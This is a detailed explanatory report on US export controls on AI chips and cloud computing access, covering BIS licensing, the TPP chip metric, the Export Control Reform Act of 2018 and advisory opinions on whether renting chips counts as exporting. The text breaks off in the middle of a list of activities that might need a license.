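# US export controls on AI computing and cloud access: restricting rivals without impairing domestic research

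## What do export controls on AI computing restrict?

Export controls are legal limits on sending goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries. Governments use them mostly for weapons and for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, chiefly to keep those chips out of China. At first the controls limited only who could buy a chip and where a seller could ship it, so a Chinese firm that could not buy a chip could still pay a data center in another country to run its programs on one. In November 2026 the US government began to restrict such rentals too, and the House of Representatives has passed a bill on the subject. Rules on renting are harder to write than rules on shipping because American companies, laboratories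 and universities depend on the same rented machines.

### Licenses and the control list

Three departments administer US export controls. State licenses munitions, Treasury administers sanctions, and Commerce licenses dual-use goods and some defense articles (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, 2021). Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles this licensing. BIS draws its authority from a permanent statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (the 2018 Act), and exercises it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

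An export license is BIS's permission for an export that the EAR would otherwise forbid. The seller applies, stating what the item is, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. BIS consults other departments, chiefly Defense, and then approves the application, sometimes with conditions, or refuses it. Each control also has a policy for reviewing applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant can show good reason for an approval. Under case-by-case review, BIS starts without that presumption. A license exception is a standing permission to export without a license if the seller meets its conditions. *Part 772*, which contains the EAR's definitions, defines exceptions separately from licenses.

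Most exports need no license. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, covers all items in the United States, US-origin items anywhere in the world, and some foreign-made products that contain American parts or derive from American technology. The foreign-made products matter because factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. An item "subject to the EAR" falls under BIS's authority, but whether a seller needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use.

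The item side of that test depends on the Commerce Control List. The list has ten categories, from nuclear materials (0) to propulsion and space vehicles (9), and each category has five groups, lettered A to E, for equipment, test and production equipment, materials, software and technology. Advanced AI chips are in entry 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment and components. BIS adds an item to the list by publishing a rule that describes it, usually by technical parameters rather than brand, and gives a reason for the control. For AI chips the main reason is "regional stability". Goods that match no entry fall into a residual class, EAR99, and mostly ship freely.

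BIS can add an entry to the control list without first asking for public comment. It imposed the first chip controls immediately and took comments afterwards. In its response to those comments, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and equipment. One commenter had complained that only a few specialists could follow the rule, and that everyone else would either break it unknowingly or "over-comply" by refusing lawful business. BIS disagreed that only specialists could follow the rule, but it did simplify the chip entry. License statistics do not record over-compliance, which is a large part of the worry about controls on cloud services.

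### Why computing became the target

The official reason for the chip controls is military. BIS argued in 2023 that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. It also argued that China sought the chips to surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies.

AI developers need data, algorithms and skilled people as well as computing, but the controls fall on chips because they are the one ingredient that officials can physically intercept. Algorithms spread through published papers, people change jobs, and anyone with access to a trained model can copy the file. Chips come from a few manufacturers and have to be shipped across borders, and officials can count how many a buyer has. That count is useful because training a leading model takes thousands of chips working together, and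 serving it to users takes many more.

The Chinese company DeepSeek raised doubts about this reasoning in January 2025, when it released R1, a model comparable to OpenAI's o1, and charged roughly 4% of OpenAI's price for access. Some observers concluded that clever engineering could substitute for chips, but *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025), an analysis for the research firm Rhodium Group, argues that developers with plenty of chips can adopt the same efficiencies and will use them to build larger models rather than shrink their computing budgets. It also notes that o1 performed better when it had more computing time to work on an answer, and that DeepSeek had named its limited access to chips as a significant obstacle. The argument rests more on incentives than on measurement, but DeepSeek's admission suggests that chips still matter.

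### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

To control chips by parameter, BIS needs a number that stands for a chip's power. It uses total processing performance (TPP). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which reprints entry 3A090, gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each of these operations multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, a step that makes up most of the computation in neural networks. The factor of 2 follows the industry practice of counting the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Including it keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it works on shorter numbers. For example, 600 trillion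 operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both give a TPP of 4,800.

Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That figure counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so MacTOPS is half of it, 989.5, and the TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or about 15,800. Two conventions keep sellers from choosing whichever figure suits them. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts. The calculation must also use the chip's rate on dense matrices, not the faster rate some chips reach on sparse ones by skipping zeros.

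The main part of the entry, 3A090.a, covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a lower TPP is also covered if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, is at least 5.92. A chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 is therefore covered if its area is about 270 square millimeters or less. Without a density test, a designer could avoid the control by replacing one large chip with several small, dense ones. Part 3A090.b covers a band of weaker data-center chips, and 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt from parts a and b if their makers neither design nor market them for data centers. This exemption covers most consumer graphics cards.

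Because TPP adds up across chips, it can also measure a data center or a whole country's imports. People usually convert the total into H100-equivalents by dividing by the TPP of one H100. A cap of 790 million TPP, which BIS once planned to place on many countries' imports, comes to about 50,000 H100-equivalents. The unit is rather crude because it measures peak arithmetic but not how fast data reaches the processor, which often limits how much of that arithmetic a chip can do. BIS has had to supplement TPP with a separate limit on memory bandwidth.

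### The controls from 2022 to 2026

BIS sorts destinations into lettered country groups. Group D:5, the most important for AI chips, contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS takes the group's membership from a State Department list, which prevails if the two differ, according to *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups*. Macau is not in D:5, but the chip rules treat it the same way, and US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China.

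BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) began the controls by putting advanced chips on the control list. It also added an end-use control, a license requirement based on what an item is for, on certain items bound for supercomputers in China. These rules stopped sales of Nvidia's H100 there. In October 2023 BIS rewrote entry 3A090 so that it covered the H800, a version Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, and extended the license requirement to more countries. It added controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 BIS loosened the controls on chips of the class of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100 with more memory, by replacing a presumption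 of denial with case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased licensing only for chips with a TPP under 21,000, about 1.3 H100-equivalents, and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers and that the total computing power China and Macau receive from that chip model will be no more than half of what the United States has from it. An independent American laboratory must test every shipment. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities outside China, so a Chinese firm had a better chance of getting a license for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Singapore.

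The controls have since expanded again to cover more countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers now need licenses not only for D:5 and Macau but also for groups D:1 and D:4, which BIS keeps for national security and missile technology reasons, and for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the US can still receive chips in those five countries without a license, subject to conditions.

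### Three ways to rent

The January 2026 rule requires an exporter to give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries if a buyer in China plans to rent out its machines. The rule names only "infrastructure as a service", which is one of three kinds of rental in the industry.

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is the rental of raw machines. A start-up might rent a server with eight H100s from Amazon Web Services by the hour, install its own software and train any model it likes. Platform as a service (PaaS) is the rental of a managed environment to build on. A hospital could use Amazon's SageMaker to train a model on its own scans while Amazon sets up and runs the machines. Software as a service (SaaS) is the use of a finished program over a network, such as typing a question into ChatGPT.

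In all three cases the chip stays where it is, and for years BIS advisory opinions on cloud computing held that providing such a service was not in itself an export. But the differences matter when writing a rule. An IaaS customer with enough machines can build a new frontier model, which the chip controls are meant to prevent, while a ChatGPT user only gets answers from similar hardware. A rule that covers "remote access" without specifying the kind applies to both.

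### Foreign persons and deemed exports

Export controls also apply inside the United States. Under the EAR, if someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the release counts as an export to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. A conversation can be a release, and so can a look at equipment that reveals how it works. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. The term also covers any organization that is neither incorporated in the United States nor organized to do business there.

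A graduate student from China on a student visa can log in to her Boston university's cluster of H100s and train a model without anyone exporting anything. The chips stay in Massachusetts, and using a machine does not by itself reveal the technology behind it. Compliance guidance from the University of Pittsburgh accordingly states that a foreign person in the United States may operate controlled equipment without a license. But if a company working with her laboratory shows her unpublished, controlled plans for manufacturing such a chip, that is a deemed export to China, and the company may need a license before the meeting. If she later becomes a permanent resident, she is no longer a foreign person and the same meeting needs no license. If she instead takes Canadian citizenship and remains on a visa, the EAR treats the release as an export to Canada. The State Department's munitions rules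 are stricter on this point because they count every country of which a person is or ever was a citizen, and any in which the person now holds permanent residency, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* notes.

The student can use the cluster freely because the law distinguishes using a chip from receiving one. A Chinese AI company relied on the same distinction when it rented H100s in Malaysia. BIS said it acted in November 2026 to stop buyers from getting around the chip restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

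If the controls cover only the shipment of chips, a firm that may not buy a chip can rent one and train much the same model. If they also cover access, whoever runs the machines must decide who may log in. Many of these operators are American cloud providers, AI laboratories and universities, whose users include many foreign persons with no connection to any military. Depending on how Congress or BIS drafts the rule, the student in Boston could need a license for routine work.

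## What power over AI does the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 give?

The 2018 Act lets the president, acting mainly through the Commerce Department, control the export of almost any product, software or technical knowledge from the United States. Its export-control provisions do not mention artificial intelligence or cloud computing, so BIS has had to apply to both definitions better suited to shipments and blueprints.

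The 2018 Act, which Congress passed as part of that year's defense authorization, has no expiration date, unlike earlier export-control laws. Fergusson and colleagues trace the modern system to 1940, when Congress let the president restrict exports of military equipment, and to the Export Control Act of 1949, which allowed controls to protect the domestic economy, further foreign policy and guard national security. The last of the temporary laws, from 1979, lapsed for good in 2001. Presidents then kept the EAR in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year. The law firm Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) describes most of the 2018 Act as existing BIS practice written into law, with some extra investigative powers and one new mandate, section 1758, on emerging technologies.

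### A policy of restriction and of leadership

The Act is codified in sections 4801 to 4852 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50* (2021). Its statement of policy has eleven paragraphs, some of which call on the government to control exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential and harm US security. They also call on it to limit the spread of weapons, preserve American military superiority and carry out foreign policy, including the protection of human rights.

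Under other paragraphs, the government may use export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only as far as necessary. Congress also declared that national security requires the United States to keep its leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing, and that this leadership depends on American companies being competitive abroad. Officials must therefore evaluate the effect of controls on US leadership "on an ongoing basis" and apply what they learn when they impose new ones. Congress added that unilateral US controls are generally less effective on items that buyers can easily get elsewhere.

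The final paragraph permits the use of the Act's powers "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the other ten. Read literally, that would require each control to serve military superiority, commercial competitiveness and coordination with allies at once, which few controls could do. Supporters and opponents of a control on cloud access can each cite a paragraph that favors their position.

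### Power over items, and over some activities

The Act's main power covers items. An item is a commodity, software or technology, and technology includes the information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. The president must control three kinds of movement:

- An export is the shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, or a deemed export inside it.
- A reexport is the shipment of an item from one foreign country to another, or the release of technology or source code to a foreign person abroad.
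- An in-country transfer is a change in an item's user or use within one foreign country.

Shipping an H100 from California to a buyer in Malaysia is an export. If the buyer sends the chip on to China, that is a reexport, and if it sells the chip to another company in Kuala Lumpur, that is an in-country transfer. The controls apply equally to any form of transaction, including a purchase, a joint venture and a delivery between two branches of one company.

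The Act also covers some conduct in which no item is transferred. The president must control activities of US persons, anywhere in the world, that relate to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, whole plants for making chemical weapons precursors, foreign maritime nuclear projects or foreign military intelligence services. In December 2022 Congress widened the last category to "foreign military, security, or intelligence services", according to the 2024 printing of *Title 50* of the U.S. Code. US persons include citizens, American companies and anyone in the country. This is the closest the Act comes to a general power over services. An American cloud provider that rented chips to a foreign intelligence agency could need a license even if the chips stayed in the United States. The power would not cover renting the same chips to an ordinary Chinese software company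 unless the work related to one of the listed subjects.

Congress gave the Commerce Department sixteen specific powers to carry out the Act. Commerce keeps a list of controlled items and a list of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security. It issues licenses, attaches conditions to them and revokes them. It must have a process for judging whether enough of a comparable foreign product is available to defeat a control. It can also tell an exporter "individually by specific notice" that it needs a license. This power is the basis for is-informed letters, which BIS uses to impose a requirement on one company without publishing a rule. In June 2026, Commerce used a letter to Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two AI models.

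The sixteenth authority is a catch-all that lets Commerce "undertake any other action as is necessary to carry out this subchapter", provided no other law forbids it. But Commerce may not use the Act to regulate material that the 1977 emergency-powers statute exempts, chiefly personal communications, humanitarian donations and most publications, films and similar works.

### Licenses and penalties

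Applying for a license is free, and Commerce must tell applicants why it refuses one. Commerce must also refuse any export that would significantly harm the US defense industrial base, for instance by making a product scarcer for the Defense Department. Congress recommended that officials generally decide within 30 days but did not set a deadline. A buyer of servers can perhaps wait that long, but cloud customers rent chips by the hour. Requiring a license for cloud access would therefore be unworkable for routine users without some standing permission, which the Act lets Commerce create.

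A willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Commerce can also impose civil penalties, including a ban on exporting and a fine of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The act makes it an offense to use, sell, lend or service an item while knowing that someone has exported it illegally. A company that knowingly runs smuggled H100s in its data center therefore risks a penalty even if it had no part in the smuggling. A customer who knowingly rents them arguably does too, since renting a chip means using it.

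BIS agents can subpoena records, work undercover and check on shipments after delivery. But the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2025 Comprehensive List of Recommendations* (2025) describes "significant gaps in enforcement" that have appeared since 2018. The commission, which advises Congress, blames the division of responsibility among several agencies and recommends consolidating authority over export controls and sanctions in one entity.

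### Weak review by courts and the public

The Administrative Procedure Act requires most federal agencies to publish proposed rules and take comments before the rules take effect, and it lets people sue to overturn arbitrary rules. Congress exempted nearly everything Commerce does under the 2018 Act from these requirements and lawsuits. The main exception is civil penalties, which require notice and a chance for a hearing.

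Congress kept some oversight for itself in place of public procedure. The president must notify two congressional committees before amending the EAR, and Commerce must report every December on matters including the effect of controls on US scientific and technological leadership. License applications and decisions stay confidential unless Commerce finds that releasing them would serve the national interest. Congressional committees can see them on request, but outside researchers trying to measure a control's effects usually cannot.

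A company can still sue Commerce for acting ultra vires, meaning beyond its legal powers. The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022) illustrates how hard such a suit is to win. In 2020 Commerce accused Changji Esquel, which ran a spinning mill in Xinjiang, of using forced labor and put it on the Entity List, whose members generally cannot receive US exports. The company denied the accusation and argued that Commerce had no power to list a company for human rights abuses. It pointed out that the provision on listing foreign persons refers only to a paragraph about weapons, terrorism, hostile military programs and critical infrastructure, while human rights appear in a different paragraph.

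The appeals court found that this argument was unlikely to succeed and refused to suspend the listing. A challenger must show that Commerce plainly exceeded its powers and broke a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. An ordinary misreading of the law is not enough. The judges reasoned that no provision forbade listings over human rights, and that the catch-all authority allowed them because protecting human rights is one of the Act's stated purposes. They also deferred to the executive branch on foreign affairs and national security. The Supreme Court later told courts in *Loper Bright* (2024) to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws, but it based that decision on the Administrative Procedure Act, from which these controls are exempt.

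FedEx lost a similar case the same month. BIS holds that a firm can be liable for aiding a forbidden export without knowing about it, and FedEx argued that a carrier should be liable only if it knows. *Contrary to National Security*, an article in the *Columbia Journal of Transnational Law*, suggests that FedEx might have done better under the Administrative Procedure Act's ordinary standard. The article deals with parcels, but a cloud provider whose customer hides its true owner would be in much the same position as FedEx if Congress or BIS made access to chips a controlled transaction.

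These rulings also weaken the policy statement as a protection for research. A university could argue that a control damages American leadership in science, but it would have to identify a specific command that Commerce had disobeyed. A general duty to weigh leadership against security leaves Commerce broad discretion.

### Section 1758 and emerging technologies

Section 1758 (section 4817 in the U.S. Code) contains more exact instructions. It came out of a dispute over the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American companies. A bill in Congress would have let the committee also review American technology companies' joint ventures abroad. According to Akin Gump, critics thought this would catch many harmless investments and still miss dangerous transfers, because a company could simply sell the same technology.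 Congress instead had the export-control agencies identify the technologies and control them in every kind of transaction.

The president must run a "regular, ongoing" process with the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that existing control lists do not cover. Congress did not define "emerging" or "foundational". The agencies draw on public and classified information, reviews of foreign investments and technical advisory committees. They must consider the technology's development in other countries, the effect a control may have on its development in the United States, and how well the control would limit its spread abroad. The process must also include a period for public notice and comment, although the Act generally exempts export controls from that requirement.

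Once the agencies have identified a technology, Commerce sets the controls. At a minimum, it must require a license for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo, so the requirement covers China. It can impose interim controls, such as a notice to one company, before it publishes fuller regulations. The State Department then proposes the control to the multilateral export-control groups that the United States belongs to. If a group has not adopted the control after three years, American officials decide whether the United States should keep it unilaterally.

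Congress was mainly concerned here with know-how that would let another country build its own industry. Commerce does not have to require a license for a finished product that the seller generally offers to its customers, or for equipment that the recipient could not use to produce critical technologies. AI chips fit this scheme badly because a chip such as the H100 is a finished product, but the government worries about the models a buyer could produce with it.

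The duty to consider a control's effect on development in the United States is the Act's most specific protection for domestic research. The law firm Akin Gump called it "a high bar" for controls that no other country shares, because such controls tend to discourage research and investment at home. The firm supported that claim with reasoning and history but gave no figures. It also noted that the administration could control the same technologies without section 1758, because BIS could already add items to the control list on its own. BIS can therefore avoid the comment period and the three factors by using its general powers, as it did with the chip controls of October 2022.

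### What BIS did with the mandate

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began with a request for comments, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, published on November 19, 2018. It lists 14 broad categories, from biotechnology to hypersonics. Most of the eleven examples under artificial intelligence are whole fields of research, such as neural networks, computer vision, speech processing and natural language processing, but the last two are "AI cloud technologies" and "AI chipsets". BIS asked how to define an emerging technology, how far each one had developed in the US and abroad, and how a control would affect US leadership. It proposed no rule and said it did not want to extend its authority to fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists intend to publish.

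BIS did not explain what it meant by AI cloud technologies. Under the Act's definition of technology, the phrase would most naturally cover the knowledge needed to build or run a cloud platform for AI. Renting time on such a platform gives a customer computing power but little of that knowledge, so a control on the technology might not have covered rentals. Commenters on the notice included universities and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose letter drew on its work on AI exports (CSET 2019).

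The first AI control that followed was tiny by comparison. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) covers one kind of program for finding objects in satellite pictures and similar data. To fall under the control, a program had to do four things:

1. Give the user a graphical interface for marking examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house, along with examples of things that are not that object.
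2. Adjust the positive examples to a common scale, color and rotation.
3. Use both sets of examples to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model suited to images.
4. Use the trained network to find the object in other images by matching its rotational pattern.

The entry did not cover a program that lacked any one of these features, so a developer who trained a similar network from a command line, with no graphical interface, needed no license under it. For software the entry did cover, BIS required a license for every destination except Canada and reviewed applications case by case.

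The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) called the software an emerging technology, but BIS had not used section 1758 to control it. BIS used a temporary category it had created in 2012 for items that might give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. This let the rule take effect immediately, with comments afterwards. A classification in this category expires after one year unless BIS extends it, and can last at most three years, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020). During that time, BIS meant to seek agreement from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. Without that agreement, the software would return to the mostly uncontrolled class EAR99. BIS extended the control to the three-year limit, January 5, 2023 (Sandler,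 Travis & Rosenberg, *Export Controls Extended for Geospatial Imagery Software*).

*Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof, 2021), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, criticized a "significant delay" in listing emerging and foundational technologies and a lack of clarity about BIS's process. BIS had not asked for comments on foundational technologies until August 2020, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place* summarized the complaint that little had followed. BIS did use section 1758 in August 2022 for four technologies, including software for designing the transistors in the most advanced chips, but none of the broad AI fields in the 2018 notice became a control of its own.

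The delay is well documented, but it does not prove that BIS should have controlled more. Researchers in many countries work on neural networks and publish their results, so the three factors in section 1758 would have counted against most controls on general AI software. If BIS had applied the section faithfully, it might still have produced a short list, but it could have explained why.

### Flynn's case for controlling hardware

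A month after the geospatial rule, Carrick Flynn's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), written for CSET, set out which parts of AI the government could usefully control. Flynn distinguished general-purpose AI software, such as the free libraries programmers use to build and train models, from programs for one specific task. He compared a general library to a "machinist shop" in which people make specialized tools.

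He thought controls on general-purpose software would fail because it was already free online and the companies behind it wanted it to spread. Even makers of expensive commercial software often fail to stop piracy, and companies that give their libraries away have no reason to try. The controls would also cut American firms off from the outside programmers who improve their software, and they would burden small companies most. They could drive away foreign researchers, a serious risk in Silicon Valley, where more than half of technology workers were immigrants. For specialized programs and militarily sensitive data, he thought existing controls and modest extensions of them would be enough.

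Flynn preferred to control the equipment that makes advanced chips. Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands supplied about 94% of the world market for this equipment. One company made the most advanced photolithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and sold only a few dozen a year at about $116 million each. Such machines are hard to copy, steal or smuggle. He called the chips themselves "not yet a promising target", because a ban on them would push China to make its own if it could still buy the equipment. He cited the Sunway TaihuLight, the world's fastest supercomputer for two years, whose builders used Chinese processors after US controls blocked Intel's.

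The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, also recommended controls to protect American and allied advantages in hardware, particularly chip-making equipment, according to the law firm MassPoint PLLC. BIS took up the idea in October 2022, but it restricted advanced chips and chip-making equipment in the same rule instead of following the sequence Flynn proposed.

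Events since then support Flynn on software. DeepSeek published R1 for anyone to download, which no American control could have prevented. When the Biden administration proposed in January 2025 to license exports of the most capable AI models, it exempted models that developers had already published. DeepSeek's shortage of chips also lends some support to hardware controls. The evidence on substitution is less clear. Huawei and other Chinese companies have expanded production of their own AI chips, as Flynn would have expected, but China was subsidizing its chip industry before 2022, and nobody can say with confidence how much of the growth the controls caused.

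Flynn did not discuss rented computing. His case for controlling hardware depends on officials being able to find and count large, expensive objects. They can still do this with a data center full of H100s, but its users are harder to find and count because a provider can open or close an account in minutes and a customer can hide behind another company. Flynn's worry that software controls would drive foreign researchers away also applies to controls on rented computing, since those researchers need chips to do their work.

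### Computing used from afar

The Act has no explicit provision on remote access. Its definition of an export covers the shipment or transmission of an item, or the release of technology or source code. When a company in Shanghai rents an H100 in Virginia, the chip stays in Virginia while the company sends in data and instructions and gets results back. Sending those results abroad may be an export if they include controlled technology, but the computing time itself is not a commodity, software or technology.

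The statute leaves some room for a broader reading because it says that the term export "includes" these movements, which may mean that the list is incomplete. Commerce could also invoke the catch-all authority and the deference that the D.C. Circuit showed it in the Changji Esquel case. But that case was about which foreign companies could receive US goods, and nobody disputed that shipping goods to them was an export. To control rentals on the same basis, Commerce would have to expand what counts as an export by using a power to carry out export controls. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would avoid the dispute by adding remote access to the statute.

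BIS can already restrict many computing rentals abroad by controlling chip exports. A data center in Malaysia needs American chips, and BIS can refuse a license for them or grant one on condition that the operator not serve certain customers. Rentals from data centers inside the United States are harder to restrict this way. An American provider that buys its chips at home and rents remote access to them to a company in Shanghai has exported no chip, so BIS has no export license to which it could attach a condition.

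## Does renting a chip count as exporting it?

Since 2009, BIS has held that renting a chip does not count as exporting it. An export, in its view, requires an item to leave the country or controlled knowledge to reach a foreign person, and renting a chip does neither. BIS explained this in three letters replying to inquiries, and cloud companies built a worldwide business on it. The main exceptions concerned weapons and military intelligence, and they applied only if the provider knew what the customer was doing.

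### The definition of an export

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines three kinds of export. The first is an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States "in any manner", so emailing a controlled program to Munich is an export, just as mailing it on a disk is. The second is the deemed export, which can involve source code but not object code, the compiled form that machines can run but people cannot easily read. The third applies only to spacecraft. An American company that transfers ownership or control of certain satellites to a foreign buyer has exported them, even though they stay in orbit.

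Whether renting out a chip counts as an export depends on whether the provider has shipped, transmitted or released anything. BIS wrote the satellite clause for spacecraft alone, so it doesn't cover computer rentals, even though they also give the customer some control over a machine that never moves.

### The opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

In October 2008 someone asked BIS how the EAR applied to services that let customers store data or run "pre-determined programs" on a network of shared machines. Customers had to download some software, usually open source, and the provider could not see which application a customer was running. BIS (2009) replied in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". It added that providers did not have to ask about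 a customer's nationality.

Anything the provider did send the customer stayed under the EAR. Sending software that was not publicly available could be an export, as could providing non-public manuals, instructions or consulting advice on how to use the service.

BIS also had to decide who the exporter is when a foreign customer downloads the results of a computation. It said the provider is not the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit. But the EAR requires an exporter to be in the United States, so BIS said the foreign customer could not be the exporter either. Unless the provider had agreed to act as the customer's agent, the export had no exporter, and BIS did not explain who should apply for a license if the results needed one.

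The January 2011 opinion dealt with the provider's own staff. Customers sometimes keep controlled designs on rented machines, and a foreign network administrator working in the United States might see them while monitoring the system. BIS reasoned that the provider was not the exporter of its customers' files, so it made no deemed export when the administrator saw them. The lawyer Clif Burns objected in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) that someone who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology makes a deemed export even if they are not an exporter in the ordinary sense, which is why the law calls it "deemed". The text of the definition supports Burns. BIS left open whether the customer was liable for putting the designs there. Its answer covered only "user-generated technology", so a provider that showed the same administrator its own controlled designs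 would still have made a deemed export.

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) addressed programs that customers use on a server without downloading them, now called SaaS. BIS found "no export of software", because the customer sends data to the server and gets processed data back, but it allowed that there might be an export of technology. It applied the same logic to servers abroad: a company could export certain encryption software to a private host in most countries, and foreign government agencies' use of the program on that host's server was not a reexport.

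*Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)*, a later post on Burns's Export Law Blog, points out that someone who runs Photoshop on a remote server uses it just as if it were installed at home. This applies even more to chips, since a developer wants an H100 only for its arithmetic. BIS was asking what had crossed the border, but the later chip controls were meant to limit what the user could do.

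The opinions were also narrower than their later reputation suggests. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) credits the 2014 opinion with letting the SaaS industry grow without treating every customer interaction as a possible export, but also notes that all three opinions depended on specific facts, dealt with providers rather than users, and were never a complete set of rules. BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations, and leasing a thousand identical processors for months to train one model is quite different from using the shared pool of machines that the inquirer described in 2008.

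### A firm in Beijing, chips in Malaysia

Suppose that in early 2026 a firm in Beijing rented 1,000 H100s from a Malaysian-owned data center near Kuala Lumpur and trained a language model on them.

Shipping the chips to Malaysia was an export or a reexport, depending on where they came from, but a Malaysian-owned operator could buy them without a license until November 2026. Under the EAR, the shipment would have counted as an export to China if the chips had only been passing through Malaysia on their way there, but these chips stayed in Malaysia.

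The Beijing firm could not have avoided the export controls by buying the chips through a Malaysian subsidiary. BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that sellers need a license to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the subsidiary is. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a loophole. The subsidiary could still rent the same chips from a data center in Malaysia.

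Next the operator gave the firm a login and some software for managing the machines. Open-source software falls outside the EAR, but if the firm had downloaded a controlled American program from the Malaysian server, that would have been a reexport to China. An American engineer who emailed the firm non-public technical instructions from Texas would have been exporting technology. The firm's own data and training code went from China to Malaysia, which is not an export from the United States.

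Then the firm ran its training job. Under BIS's 2009 interpretation, this was not an export, because the operator sent no commodity, software or technology to Beijing. It was not a reexport either, because the chips stayed in Malaysia. An in-country transfer is harder to rule out, because one could argue that the chips got a new user when the firm logged in. BIS did not discuss this possibility in 2009, but it came up in 2025.

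Finally, the firm downloaded the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. This time a file did cross a border, from Malaysia to China. But the EAR apply to a foreign-made file only if it contains enough controlled American material or is the direct product of specified American technology. The AI Diffusion Rule included a direct-product rule for weights, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. It covered certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. BIS never enforced it, although the law firm Pillsbury concluded in 2026 that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. A control on some weights therefore remained in the regulations until BIS removed the entry that November.

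If the data center had been in Virginia, downloading the weights would have been a transmission out of the United States, and so probably an export. It still might not have needed a license, because the control list no longer has an entry for model weights. Commerce's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 raised the question of whether a model's reply to a prompt is also an export.

### When a provider needed a license anyway

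Even under the 2009 opinion, section 744.6 of the EAR required US persons to get a license for any service they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. BIS accepted that cloud computing was a service, so this rule applied even though the service itself was not subject to the EAR. A provider might also need separate permission from the Treasury to serve sanctioned countries or people.

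"Knowledge" in the EAR includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. But a provider that could not see its customers' programs and did not have to ask their nationality would seldom have had even that awareness.

BIS returned to the subject on May 13, 2025, the day after it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In a policy statement that it called "an update to previous advisory opinions", BIS (2025) said that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable weapons of mass destruction and military-intelligence uses in D:5 countries or Macau. It named three activities that might need a license:

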